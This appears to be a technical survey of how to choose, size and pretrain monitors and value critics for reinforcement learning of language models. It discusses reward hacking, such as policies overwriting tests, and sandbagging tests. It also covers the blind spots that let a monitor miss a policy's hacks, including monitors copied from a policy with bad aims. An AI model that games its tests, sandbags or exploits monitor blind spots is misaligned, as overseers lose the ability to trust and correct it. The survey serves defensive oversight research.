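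Another of their tasks is closer to monitoring. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as "Hint: A", and trained explainers to predict whether and how its answer would change without the hint. A monitor that did this well could detect when an answer depended on something it should not. After training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 83.4% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B was right about Qwen3-8B 58.1% of the time. Qwen3-8B scored 8.9% before training, so most of its ability came from training rather than from being the model it was explaining.

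Self-explainers also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score at describing its own features, whereas Qwen3-8B reached only 35% of its final score, which was also lower than Llama's. For a developer with few labels, this advantage may matter more than the difference in final scores.

Follow-up studies differ on how far the advantage extends. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise found no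 consistent advantage for a model explaining itself, and concluded that the explainer's general capability mattered at least as much.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the results on internal activations. A model already works in its own representational space, while any other model must first learn to translate. Li and colleagues' results fit this account. Llama-3-8B described the features of its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, as well as Llama-3.1-8B did itself, and the 70-billion-parameter model improved by ten points when its translation layer was fitted in advance. Similar activations help, and they do not require identical weights. Even that benefit may be smaller than it looks, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that standard tests of this kind can be solved without the target model's internals.

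It is sensible to start a monitor that reads activations from the policy or a close relative, and an earlier checkpoint may work as well as the current one. There is only weak evidence that these models have a special advantage when the monitor reads only text, so general capability is a better guide in that case. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that after a model was trained on fixed explanations of its behaviour and its behaviour then changed, the model described the new behaviour better than those explanations did. A monitor copied from the policy would not benefit in this way, because its weights no longer change with the policy's. Of these experiments, only the comparison by Cobbe and colleagues had a model detect bad outputs, which a monitor has to do.

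### Mistakes that the policy and monitor share

If a policy gets a problem wrong because it has learned something false, a copy of it will have the same false belief and may accept the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) measured this effect with 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. The paper defines *verifier gain* as the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. This estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer.

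Models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging those of other model families. More accurate solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Across pairs of models, the verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the other model's.

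This may be partly because strong reasoning models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A copy of such a policy mostly repeats a check that already missed the error. However, the verifiers in this study had no training for the task, and training on the policy's labelled mistakes might correct some of the bias.

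A different family name doesn't guarantee different mistakes, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a way to measure the overlap. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree on multiple-choice questions with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

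The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models pick the same option. To get the chance agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and suppose each spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. With $m$ options per question,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

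Two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.42. A value of zero means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often. Unlike a count of shared errors, CAPA distinguishes between two models that choose the same wrong answer and two that choose different wrong answers.

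Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Much of this arises because more accurate models also resemble the judges more, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

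Similarity also affects how much one model can learn from another's labels. Goel and colleagues took 12 pairs of models and fine-tuned the stronger model in each on labels from the weaker one. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had been less alike. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. A developer who uses a small model to label training examples for the monitor therefore has a reason to choose one from a different family than the monitor's.

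Finding a dissimilar model gets harder as models improve. Among 130 models from a public leaderboard, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. All this evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so it does not show that making a monitor less like its policy would make it stricter.

Newer models show the same pattern when they act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they provide about as much evidence as

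$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges, which is 1.4 in this case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) arrived at 2.2 for a panel of nine. Using another type of system may not help either, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models, a cheaper kind of judge, went wrong in the same places as language models.

Mixing capability levels made judges' errors more independent than mixing vendors did. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open model. The drop is partly because judges with very different error rates cannot be perfectly correlated, but the highest possible correlation at the reported accuracies is about 0.5, so 0.07 still looks low. Greater independence did not always lead to better decisions.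 A majority vote of 11 mixed judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models. On a set of safety comparisons that all the judges found hard, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

Most of these results concern wrong answers and poor choices between responses. Reward hacking is often different, because a policy can overwrite a test without holding any false belief, and a copy with the right training may recognise the trick very well. Shared blind spots should therefore matter most for flaws that the policy cannot recognise, such as a subtle bug. Another risk is that a monitor copied from a policy with bad aims shares those aims and lets the policy's outputs pass.

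### How large the monitor has to be

The most systematic recent evidence on size comes from image generation. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps, which is slow. Distribution matching distillation trains a faster *student* to produce similar images in one or a few steps, while the original model, the *teacher*, stays frozen. A third network, which Wu and colleagues call the critic, learns what the student's images look like at each stage of training. Unlike a value critic, it does not predict a reward.

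The method works with scores, which in this setting are directions. The score of a noisy image $x_t$ is the direction in which to change it to make it more probable under a given distribution. The teacher provides the score $s_T$ for the images that the student should produce, and the critic estimates the score $s_F$ for those it currently does produce. Each update moves the student's output along

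$$s_T(x_t) - s_F(x_t)$$

When the student matches the teacher and the critic is accurate, this difference is zero. If the critic is wrong, the student follows the critic's error.

Wu and colleagues trained networks in seven sizes, from 33 million to 951 million parameters, and varied the sizes of the teacher, critic and student. They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. With the student and critic both fixed at the smallest size, FID fell from 34.0 with the smallest teacher to 28.5 with a teacher of 264 million parameters. It then rose to 34.9 and 40.2 with the next two sizes, and to 247 with the largest, where training collapsed. Enlarging only the critic changed little. Enlarging the teacher and critic together improved the same small student with each increase in size, lowering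 its FID to 21.4. Every collapse in the study occurred with a critic smaller than its teacher.

The researchers then looked for a remedy that took less compute than a larger critic. Before starting distillation, they froze the student and trained the small critic on the student's images for 10,000 or 40,000 updates, but training still collapsed. A poor initial fit was therefore not the main cause. Raising the critic's learning rate to 16 times its default prevented the collapse, but FID was still 52.5. Updating the critic more often sped up early training, but a large critic still did better.

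The critic also didn't have to start from the teacher's weights. With two separately pretrained 951-million-parameter models, FID stayed between 21.0 and 21.5 whether the teacher and critic started from the same model or different ones.

For developers on a limited budget, the most useful result came from adapters. With a student of 130 million parameters and a teacher of 675 million, a fully trained critic of the student's size reached an FID of 18.6 (lower is better), and one of the teacher's size reached 11.6. Wu and colleagues also built critics by adding adapters to the frozen teacher. These all beat the small critic, with FIDs between 13.7 and 17.8, even though the smallest adapter had only 0.74 million trainable parameters. The small critic was limited mainly by the capacity of its underlying network, not by its number of trainable weights. If the same holds for monitors, a developer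 should prefer adding adapters to a large frozen model over fully training a small one.

Students that generate images in four steps produce rougher images in the early steps, and the standard critic does not receive the step number. Supplying it also helped, lowering FID from 13.9 to 11.8 with a small teacher and critic, and from 8.1 to 6.9 with large ones. Closing either the information gap or the size gap improved the result.

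There are good reasons to doubt that the collapse carries over to monitors. The critic has to describe the whole distribution of the student's images accurately enough to supply a direction for each one, whereas a monitor only has to separate good outputs from bad. The comparison that mattered was also between critic and teacher, and a monitor has no teacher to match. A critic as large as the student still failed, so the study does not show that a monitor must be as large as its policy. Two other distillation methods, in which the student copies fixed targets without a critic, did not collapse under large teachers. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to student and critic continually changing in response to each other. A monitor whose verdicts train the policy is in a similar loop, so the warning deserves some weight there, but it has little bearing on a monitor that only reads a finished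 policy's outputs.

Older work on mathematics suggests the opposite. Cobbe and colleagues used models with six billion and 175 billion parameters, sampling 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and letting a verifier pick one. They found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and suggested that verifiers might be relying on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than checking each solution thoroughly.

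This experiment gives only limited support for using small monitors. It measured how many problems the generator and verifier solved together, and a large generator supplies more correct solutions to choose from. The result shows where extra parameters help most, but not that a small verifier judges as accurately as a large one. Verifiers of 175 billion parameters also needed fewer training problems than smaller ones to become useful. In addition, the generator never adapted to the verifier. Even so, when the researchers sampled more than 400 solutions per problem, the six-billion-parameter verifier's choices got worse, because the larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it happened to rate highly. This was a mild form of the problem, since reinforcement learning searches for such solutions much more intensively than sampling does.

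*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in language models trained against each other. A generator wrote reasoning in the style of the Qwen family of models, and a discriminator learned to tell it from genuine Qwen reasoning. Wang first used a discriminator smaller than the generator, assuming that it could judge a larger model. Within a few hundred steps, it had found shortcuts that scored well on held-out pairs but gave the generator nothing to learn from, so Wang switched to a discriminator at least as large as the generator. Wang reports no sizes or scores for the failed version and no controlled comparison, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the adapter results. It also shows that a good score on held-out examples is not enough to justify a small monitor. Relative size is also a question for verifiers in prover-verifier games and discriminators in adversarial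 distillation.

A larger monitor is not necessarily stricter. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, larger verifiers were more accurate overall, but they did not reliably accept a smaller share of wrong answers, and within a model family they often accepted a larger share. Wong and colleagues found an advantage for GLM 5.1 over Qwen3 235B, but it is hard to attribute to capability alone because their policy was a Qwen model and GLM 5.1 comes from a different family.

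The developer with the coding model could reasonably start with a model from another family that is at least as capable as the policy, and train adapters for it on the policy's labelled outputs. If no such model is available, training adapters on a copy of the policy has more evidence behind it than fully training a much smaller model, and a small model from another family can provide a second opinion. In either case, a probe can screen outputs with little compute. Adapters also take little compute to train, so the developer can try several candidates on the same labels and compare their recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The test set should include bad outputs that the policy approves when asked to check its own work, since a copy is most likely to miss those.

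## Pretraining the critic while the policy is held fixed

A newly chosen monitor still lacks practice, which is easiest to provide before the policy starts to change. Developers already do this for value critics, in six steps:

1. Freeze the policy's weights.
2. Sample outputs from the policy on the kinds of problem it will train on.
3. Label each output. For a value critic, the label is the reward that the output earned.
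4. Train the critic on these labels until a chosen measure levels off, such as its error or explained variance on held-out outputs.
5. Save the critic's weights.
6. Start training the policy with this critic in place, and keep updating the critic on fresh outputs.

Freezing the policy matters because the right answer for a value critic depends on which policy will finish the output. The value of a partial output $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is

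$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s]$$

which is the average reward $R$ if $\pi$ writes the rest. While $\pi$ stays the same, every finished output provides an unbiased sample of this quantity, and the critic has an ordinary regression problem. Once $\pi$ changes, the old labels describe a policy that no longer exists. A monitor's labels last longer, since a solution that overwrites its tests is a hack whichever policy wrote it. For a monitor, what changes is the mix of outputs it has to judge.

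### How an unprepared critic shortens answers

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used actor-critic method for training language models. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems in the style of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which take a long chain of thought to solve. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the model's responses became much shorter. The reward depended only on the final answer, not on length, so the researchers looked for the cause in the critic.

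Developers often start the value critic from a reward model, because both take text as input and output a single number. But a reward model is trained to score finished answers, so it tends to give the opening of an answer a low score for being incomplete. A value critic should instead predict the average reward of the answers that could follow from that opening.

PPO turns the critic's values into an advantage for each token, which determines how strongly training encourages that token. With $T$ tokens in the answer and $r_t$ the reward at token $t$ (zero until the last one), the advantage is

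$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l \big(r_{t+l} + V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big)$$

The parameter $\lambda$, usually 0.95, controls how much weight later steps receive. A critic copied from a reward model gives higher values as the answer gets longer, even if the new tokens contribute nothing, so each difference in the sum is too large and the errors accumulate. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens had more inflated advantages. Training then favoured early tokens over late ones, and the answers became shorter.

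How much harm this does depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum reduces to $R - V(s_t)$, so the critic is only a baseline, and its errors don't change the average direction of training. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the critic's estimates for later parts of the answer partly replace the true reward, so errors in them change that direction. Yuan and colleagues argue that any value function can be used here without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the baseline term, not the later estimates. Their explanation of the shortened answers also seems to conflict with this claim.

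Another problem arises while the critic trains. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of the final reward signal, and tokens thousands of places earlier receive almost none. Value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) addresses both problems by pretraining the critic on outputs from a frozen policy and by using $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's training targets while keeping a lower value for the policy's advantages.

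### How much of the gain comes from pretraining

Yuan and colleagues report that the two fixes together raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0, but that comparison appears to mix two settings. The score of 5.6 comes from a run with a context limit of 8,000 tokens, while 49.0 matches the run with 16,000. With the shorter limit throughout, the score still rose by a large amount, from 5.6 to 41.9.

The ablation meant to isolate pretraining keeps it but drops the separate values of $\lambda$. That version scored 29.4, which would mean pretraining accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. However, its results are almost identical to those of a run that used $\lambda = 1$ for both policy and critic. If both sets of results come from the same run, the critic also benefited from an undiminished reward signal, and the score doesn't isolate pretraining. The results table also has no run that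 uses separate values of $\lambda$ without pretraining.

Comparing pretraining lengths gives clearer evidence. After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME score was 20.6 with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1 with 100 steps and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest run overfitted, but scores on science questions and programming problems barely changed between 100 and 150 steps, so some of the drop on AIME may be noise. The critic's loss fell quickly while it learned the range of the rewards, then slowly while it learned which tokens made success more likely. The researchers attribute much of the benefit to the slow phase, which a developer would miss by stopping when the loss first began to flatten.

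An untrained critic can be much worse than no critic. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks on a Linux command line, with a value critic of the same size. In a run with an untrained critic, explained variance started at −33.6, meaning the variance of the critic's errors was almost 35 times the variance of the rewards. Explained variance was negative at 30 of the 58 logged steps. In the main run, which began with a trained critic, it was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

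The two runs differ in more than the critic's preparation. The first run scored each task as a pass or a fail, while the main run used different tasks and divided the number of tests passed by 20. Tasks in the main run had a median of four tests and a maximum of about 35, so a critic could explain much of the variation in reward just by recognising which tasks had many tests. Yang and colleagues also did not hold the policy fixed during the warm-up. They trained it together with the critic on the pass-or-fail tasks for one epoch, then kept only the critic. Their result is better evidence that a trained critic can carry over to new tasks and a new reward scale, since the critic needed only two rollouts to recalibrate.

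Higher explained variance did not always help the policy. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate made its explained variance turn positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues concluded that the rewards carried too little information. If almost every attempt at a hard task earns zero, even a perfect critic can only predict values close to zero. A monitor has the same limitation when its labels put outputs of very different quality in one class.

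### Which outputs to train on

The choice of outputs for pretraining the critic can matter as much as whether the developer pretrains it at all. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to decide when to use a search engine or run a calculation in Python. Their critic estimated the probability of a correct final answer before and after each tool call. They used the change in that estimate as the step's advantage, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$ and makes the policy depend heavily on the critic.

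To pretrain the critic, they sampled 32,000 attempts from the policy before its reinforcement learning began. They asked each question five times without tools to separate the questions the model could sometimes answer from those it never could. They then collected attempts at both kinds, half with tools forbidden and half with tools required, so that the data would include cases where tools helped, made no difference and introduced mistakes. A program labelled each attempt by whether its final answer was correct. For comparison, they trained one critic for the same number of steps on randomly chosen attempts and gave another no pretraining.

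| Warm-up | AUC, 7B | Calibration error, 7B | HotpotQA score, 7B | Average of five benchmarks, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected attempts | 0.93 | 0.043 | 47.9 | 48.0 |
| Random attempts | 0.72 | 0.137 | 43.8 | 43.6 |
| None | 0.54 | 0.238 | 39.2 | 39.8 |

The AUC measures how well the critic separated questions the model could answer unaided from those it could not. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of success and the actual success rate. HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require two facts. The 7B scores without the selected attempts come from single runs, but the 3B scores are averages of three runs and follow the same order. Based on those averages, random attempts provided a little under half of the total benefit, and selecting the attempts provided the rest.

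The exact warm-up recipe mattered less, since changing the definition of an answerable question, the proportions of easy and hard questions, or the search engine lowered the 3B average by at most about 1.2 points. All of these variants still paired attempts with tools and attempts without them, so that contrast may account for much of the gain. A developer could build a similar contrast for a monitor by pairing honest solutions with hacks of the same problems.

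Kumar and colleagues also required the critic to pass a test before policy training began. On held-out attempts, it needed an AUC of at least 0.70 and an explained variance of at least 0.45. In at least 60% of cases, its estimate also had to move in the right direction after a search. The critic trained on random attempts passed the AUC threshold with 0.72 even though its predictions clustered too closely around the average, so the developer should test calibration too.

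The design may exaggerate the benefit because the critic shared most of its network with the policy. Training the critic changed the shared weights, even though the researchers made no policy updates during the warm-up. An untrained critic in this arrangement can damage the policy directly, which a separate monitor cannot do. When the researchers gave the same warm-up to a more conventional PPO method, its HotpotQA score rose by 5.3 points, compared with 8.7 for their own method. We would expect this difference if a good critic matters more to a method that relies on it more.

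The warm-up also required a lot of compute. For the 7B model, it took about 420 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, compared with about 400 for training the policy. Generating attempts with tools took roughly 300 of the warm-up hours, and fitting the critic took only 110. Data collection would probably take up an even larger share of the warm-up for a monitor that needs careful human labels.

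A frozen policy can only provide the kinds of output it already produces. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a 35-billion-parameter model wrote more than 24,000 tokens, it was right only 5.0% of the time before reinforcement learning and 61.8% of the time after 1,600 training steps. A critic pretrained only on the early outputs would learn that long answers are nearly always wrong, shortly before training made most of them correct.

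Shen and colleagues pretrained one critic on outputs from policies of several strengths and another on outputs from the initial policy alone. The policy trained with the first critic reached an average of 80.78 on seven benchmarks, and the policy trained with the second reached 79.86. The first critic also predicted rewards better early in training, but the second gradually caught up. This is weak evidence that outputs from varied policies help, because the first critic learned from five times as many outputs and nearly ten times as many tokens. The final scores also differ by less than one point, and the researchers did not measure how much scores vary between repeated runs.

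Pretraining a monitor requires examples of hacking, which a fixed policy may rarely produce. At the 0.09% starting rate of hacking in *Steering RL Training*, a developer would have to sample about 1.1 million outputs to collect 1,000 examples. More practical sources are an earlier training run that ended in hacking, another model that already hacks, or the fixed policy prompted to cheat. These examples may differ from the hacks the policy later finds on its own, so the developer still needs to label new outputs once the policy starts training.

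Shen and colleagues also describe how large gradients in a new scoring head can slow learning in the rest of the network, a problem that affects any monitor with such a head. Suppose the head multiplies the model's internal state $h$ by weights $w$, and the prediction is off by $e$. The gradient for the head is $e\,h$, while the gradient passed back to the rest of the network is $e\,w$, which is tiny when $w$ is small. In their 35B critic, the head had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first ten updates. Training software usually shrinks the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, so a large gradient in the head makes the rest of the gradient even smaller.

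Starting the head with smaller weights lowered the critic's average loss over the first 20 updates from 0.72 to 0.45, and its final loss from 0.24 to 0.21. Raising the gradient limit from 1 to 10 cut the share of updates it affected from 99.7% to 12.5%, but left the final loss unchanged. The evidence for using smaller initial weights is therefore stronger than the evidence for raising the gradient limit.

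### What a critic has to know about the policy

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a strong general model can do without this preparation. They gave GPT-5 partial solutions that the much weaker Qwen3-8B-Base had written for mathematics problems, and asked it to predict the probability that the weaker model would finish each one correctly. The researchers estimated the true probability by having Qwen3-8B-Base complete each partial solution several times. They also trained a critic from the same 8B model and compared its mean squared error with GPT-5's, with and without the policy's size and average success rate in the prompt.

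| Critic | Error without the facts | Error with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompt only | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompt only | 0.308 | 0.299 |
| The same model after imitating GPT-5 | 0.164 | 0.137 |
| The same model after also training on outcomes | 0.058 | 0.051 |

The facts helped GPT-5, but an 8B critic trained on the policy's actual results had less than half GPT-5's error. Being able to solve a problem isn't enough to predict whether a weaker model will solve it. This matters most for a monitor that has to predict what a policy will do next, for example to stop an agent partway through a task. A monitor that reads finished outputs needs less information about the policy's ability, because whether a solution overwrote its tests doesn't depend on that ability.

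Unlike a conventional value critic, this one writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which the researchers rescale to a probability $\hat v$. They trained it in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitated reasoning written by GPT-5, which taught it the format and kept its reasoning to a manageable length. Then, with the policy frozen, reinforcement learning gave it the reward

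$$1 - (r - \hat v)^2$$

where $r$ is 1 if the policy's solution turned out to be correct and 0 otherwise. If the true probability of success is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \hat v)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (p - \hat v)^2$$

The critic cannot affect the first term, so it does best by reporting $p$. One observed outcome per solution is therefore enough for training, although measuring $p$ would take many outcomes. Shan and colleagues found that the second stage could improve accuracy without the first stage, which mainly stabilised the length of the reasoning.

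They also trained conventional critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, repeating each size ten times. Larger conventional critics were hardly more accurate, whereas the critics that reasoned first improved steadily with size. In another test, the critics had to pick the best of eight possible next steps in a solution. The reasoning critic chose correctly 33.2% of the time and the conventional one 20.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This test resembles monitoring more closely than overall error does, because all eight candidates belong to the same problem.

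The effect on the policy was smaller. Its average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with the reasoning critic and 50.4% with a pretrained conventional critic, and each training iteration took about 2.1 times as much compute as standard PPO.

### Labels for critique models

Value critics get their labels from rewards that the training process already computes. A critique model, which describes the flaws it finds in an output, needs more than these rewards, because a failed test shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the mistake.

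Developers can obtain labels by planting mistakes. For CriticGPT, a 2024 model that critiques code, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it during a review. The contractors then compared critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons and used reinforcement learning to train the critic against it. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, although the models also reported bugs that did not exist.

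A developer could prepare a monitor in the same way by editing honest solutions so that they overwrite their tests. This supplies bad examples before the policy has learned to produce any, and the editor knows where each flaw is. But edited code may contain other signs of tampering, such as a change in style, and a monitor that relies on those would miss the policy's own hacks. The developer should therefore keep some naturally occurring hacks to test the monitor, even if there are too few for training.

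Tasks with known answers make it possible to train critique models without having people judge each critique. CTRL, a 2025 method for code, trains a critic in two stages while the model that writes solutions stays fixed. The critic first learns from example critiques written with the help of test results. Then, in the reinforcement learning stage, it writes a critique, the fixed model revises its solution, and the critic gets a reward if the revision passes the tests. In the best reported case, several rounds of critique and revision roughly doubled the share of problems solved.

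The reward in CTRL measures how much a critique helps, which is not quite what a monitor needs. A critic could earn it by suggesting a correct solution without identifying what was wrong with the original. Critique-RL, also from 2025, found that critics trained only on the success of revisions gave more constructive feedback but remained poor at telling good answers from bad ones. It therefore splits reinforcement learning into two stages. In the first, the critic earns rewards for correct verdicts. In the second, it also earns rewards for critiques that lead to better revisions, with a constraint that preserves its ability to judge.

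A monitor that only has to flag bad outputs gets most of the training it needs from the stage that rewards correct verdicts. The later stage becomes useful if people have to act on the monitor's explanations. Both methods need tasks whose answers a program can check, so they cannot directly provide labels for misbehaviour that the program misses. Developers can get those labels by planting flaws, but only for kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of.

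### A general pretraining objective for oversight

All these critics learn one task from one kind of label. *Foundation Models for Oversight*, from the AI research organisation Transluce, proposes much broader preparation, in which a model learns to predict the results of many different experiments on the model it will oversee, called the subject. Transluce hopes this will build general knowledge that later oversight training can draw on, as next-word prediction has done for language models.

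Each experiment is a Python program that can prompt the subject, fine-tune it, or read and change its internal activations. One example tests for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The program generates 20 tasks from a written description, gives each to the subject with and without a label marking it as a safety evaluation, and has a judge model rate the skill of the replies from 0 to 10. It then records whether the average rating was more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

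The training text contains the program's code and its recorded results, and the overseer learns to predict each result from what comes before it. The order of the results determines what it learns. If the task description $x$ comes first and the test result $y$ second, the overseer learns to predict whether the subject will sandbag on a given kind of task. If the result comes first, it has to infer which tasks could have produced it, following Bayes' rule:

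$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$$

An overseer that has learned this can answer a question such as "On which tasks does this model sandbag?" by proposing task descriptions, which a person can check by running the program. The term $p(x)$ is the distribution of descriptions in the training data. If those descriptions are unnatural, the overseer's proposals will be too. Transluce lists the choice of inputs as one of the problems it still has to solve.

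Running the programs produces the training labels, so no person has to write them. Transluce argues that the data "can never be 'wrong'", which is true only in the sense that the program did produce the recorded result. Many of the programs use a language model as judge. In the sandbagging example, the result shows that the judge's ratings fell, which is evidence of sandbagging only if the judge is reliable and the label had no other effect on the replies. An overseer trained on such data would learn to predict the judge's mistakes as well as the subject's behaviour.

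Under the plan, a language model would write about 100,000 programs from descriptions of experiments in some 10,000 machine-learning papers. With 10,000 inputs for each program, this would give a billion training sequences and about a trillion tokens. Collecting them could require a lot of computation, since the sandbagging program alone needs 40 replies from the subject and 40 ratings for each input. The results would also describe only one version of the subject, so the developer might have to repeat many experiments after further training.

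After this pretraining, Transluce would use reinforcement learning to help the overseer find rare behaviour, such as a prompt that makes the subject encourage self-harm. The overseer would propose a distribution $q$ over prompts and responses and earn, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\log p_0(x) + \log p_S(y \mid x) - \log q(x,y) + \lambda J(x,y)\big]$$

Here $p_0(x)$ measures how natural the prompt is, $p_S(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the subject gives that response, $J$ is a judge's verdict on whether the response shows the behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that verdict. The term $-\log q$ rewards variety, so the overseer earns more reward by finding a family of prompts than by repeating one. A last round of fine-tuning would teach the overseer to turn questions in ordinary language into programs.

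Transluce has so far supported the proposal with worked examples that express oversight questions as programs. The questions concern hidden goals, different treatment of different users, and reasoning that does not affect the answer. Transluce reports no results from a trained overseer, and the sample run in its reinforcement learning plan is imagined. In earlier work, it found prompts that elicit some rare behaviours using evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies the most successful prompts. The plan uses that method as a standard for the new overseer to match.

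The first trial would use a model of one to eight billion parameters and a few experiments, with about 10,000 training sequences for each experiment. It would test whether prediction error falls steadily and whether the overseer gets better at finding prompts that produce a requested behaviour. The second stage would use models of 8 to 30 billion parameters and around 100 kinds of experiment. It would be the first test of the central claim, that practice on many experiments improves performance on each one.

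## Warm-up length and update ratios

After pretraining, the developer must decide how long to warm up the monitor on the current policy's outputs. Once both models are training, the developer also sets the update ratio, the number of monitor updates per policy update. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial training, where a warm-up can be too short or too long.

### Two ways to leave the policy with nothing to learn

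In the original GAN, the generator tries to lower $\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a generated sample is real. The discriminator first computes a raw score $\ell$, called the logit, and then squashes it into a probability, $D = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. The generator's gradient passes through this logit, and its size there depends on the loss:

$$\frac{d}{d\ell}\log(1-D) = -D \qquad\qquad \frac{d}{d\ell}\big(-\log D\big) = -(1-D)$$

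Suppose a well-trained discriminator gives a generated image a 0.1% chance of being real, so $D = 0.001$. With the original loss, the gradient has size 0.001, so the generator learns almost nothing from an image that badly needs improving. With the $-\log D$ loss, the gradient has size 0.999. *From GAN to WGAN* (Weng, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers froze a generator, trained a new discriminator against it and measured the gradient under the original loss. In the best case, the gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator updates.

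Language models output discrete tokens, so gradients can't flow from the discriminator back through the text. The policy receives the discriminator's score only as a reward, and the same problem appears as rewards that barely differ. If two outputs have $D = 0.001$ and $D = 0.002$, their rewards differ by 0.001 under $-\log(1-D)$ and by 0.69 under $\log D$.

An uninformed overseer causes a different failure, which depends on how the training method uses the scores. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models without a value critic, samples several outputs for each prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of output $i$ is

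$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $r$ holds the rewards of the whole group. Suppose an untrained monitor gives four outputs the scores 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. Their standard deviation is 0.0071, so the advantages are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. A well-informed monitor that scored the same outputs 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 would produce exactly the same advantages. The normalisation has turned a difference of 0.01, which may mean nothing, into a full-strength training signal.

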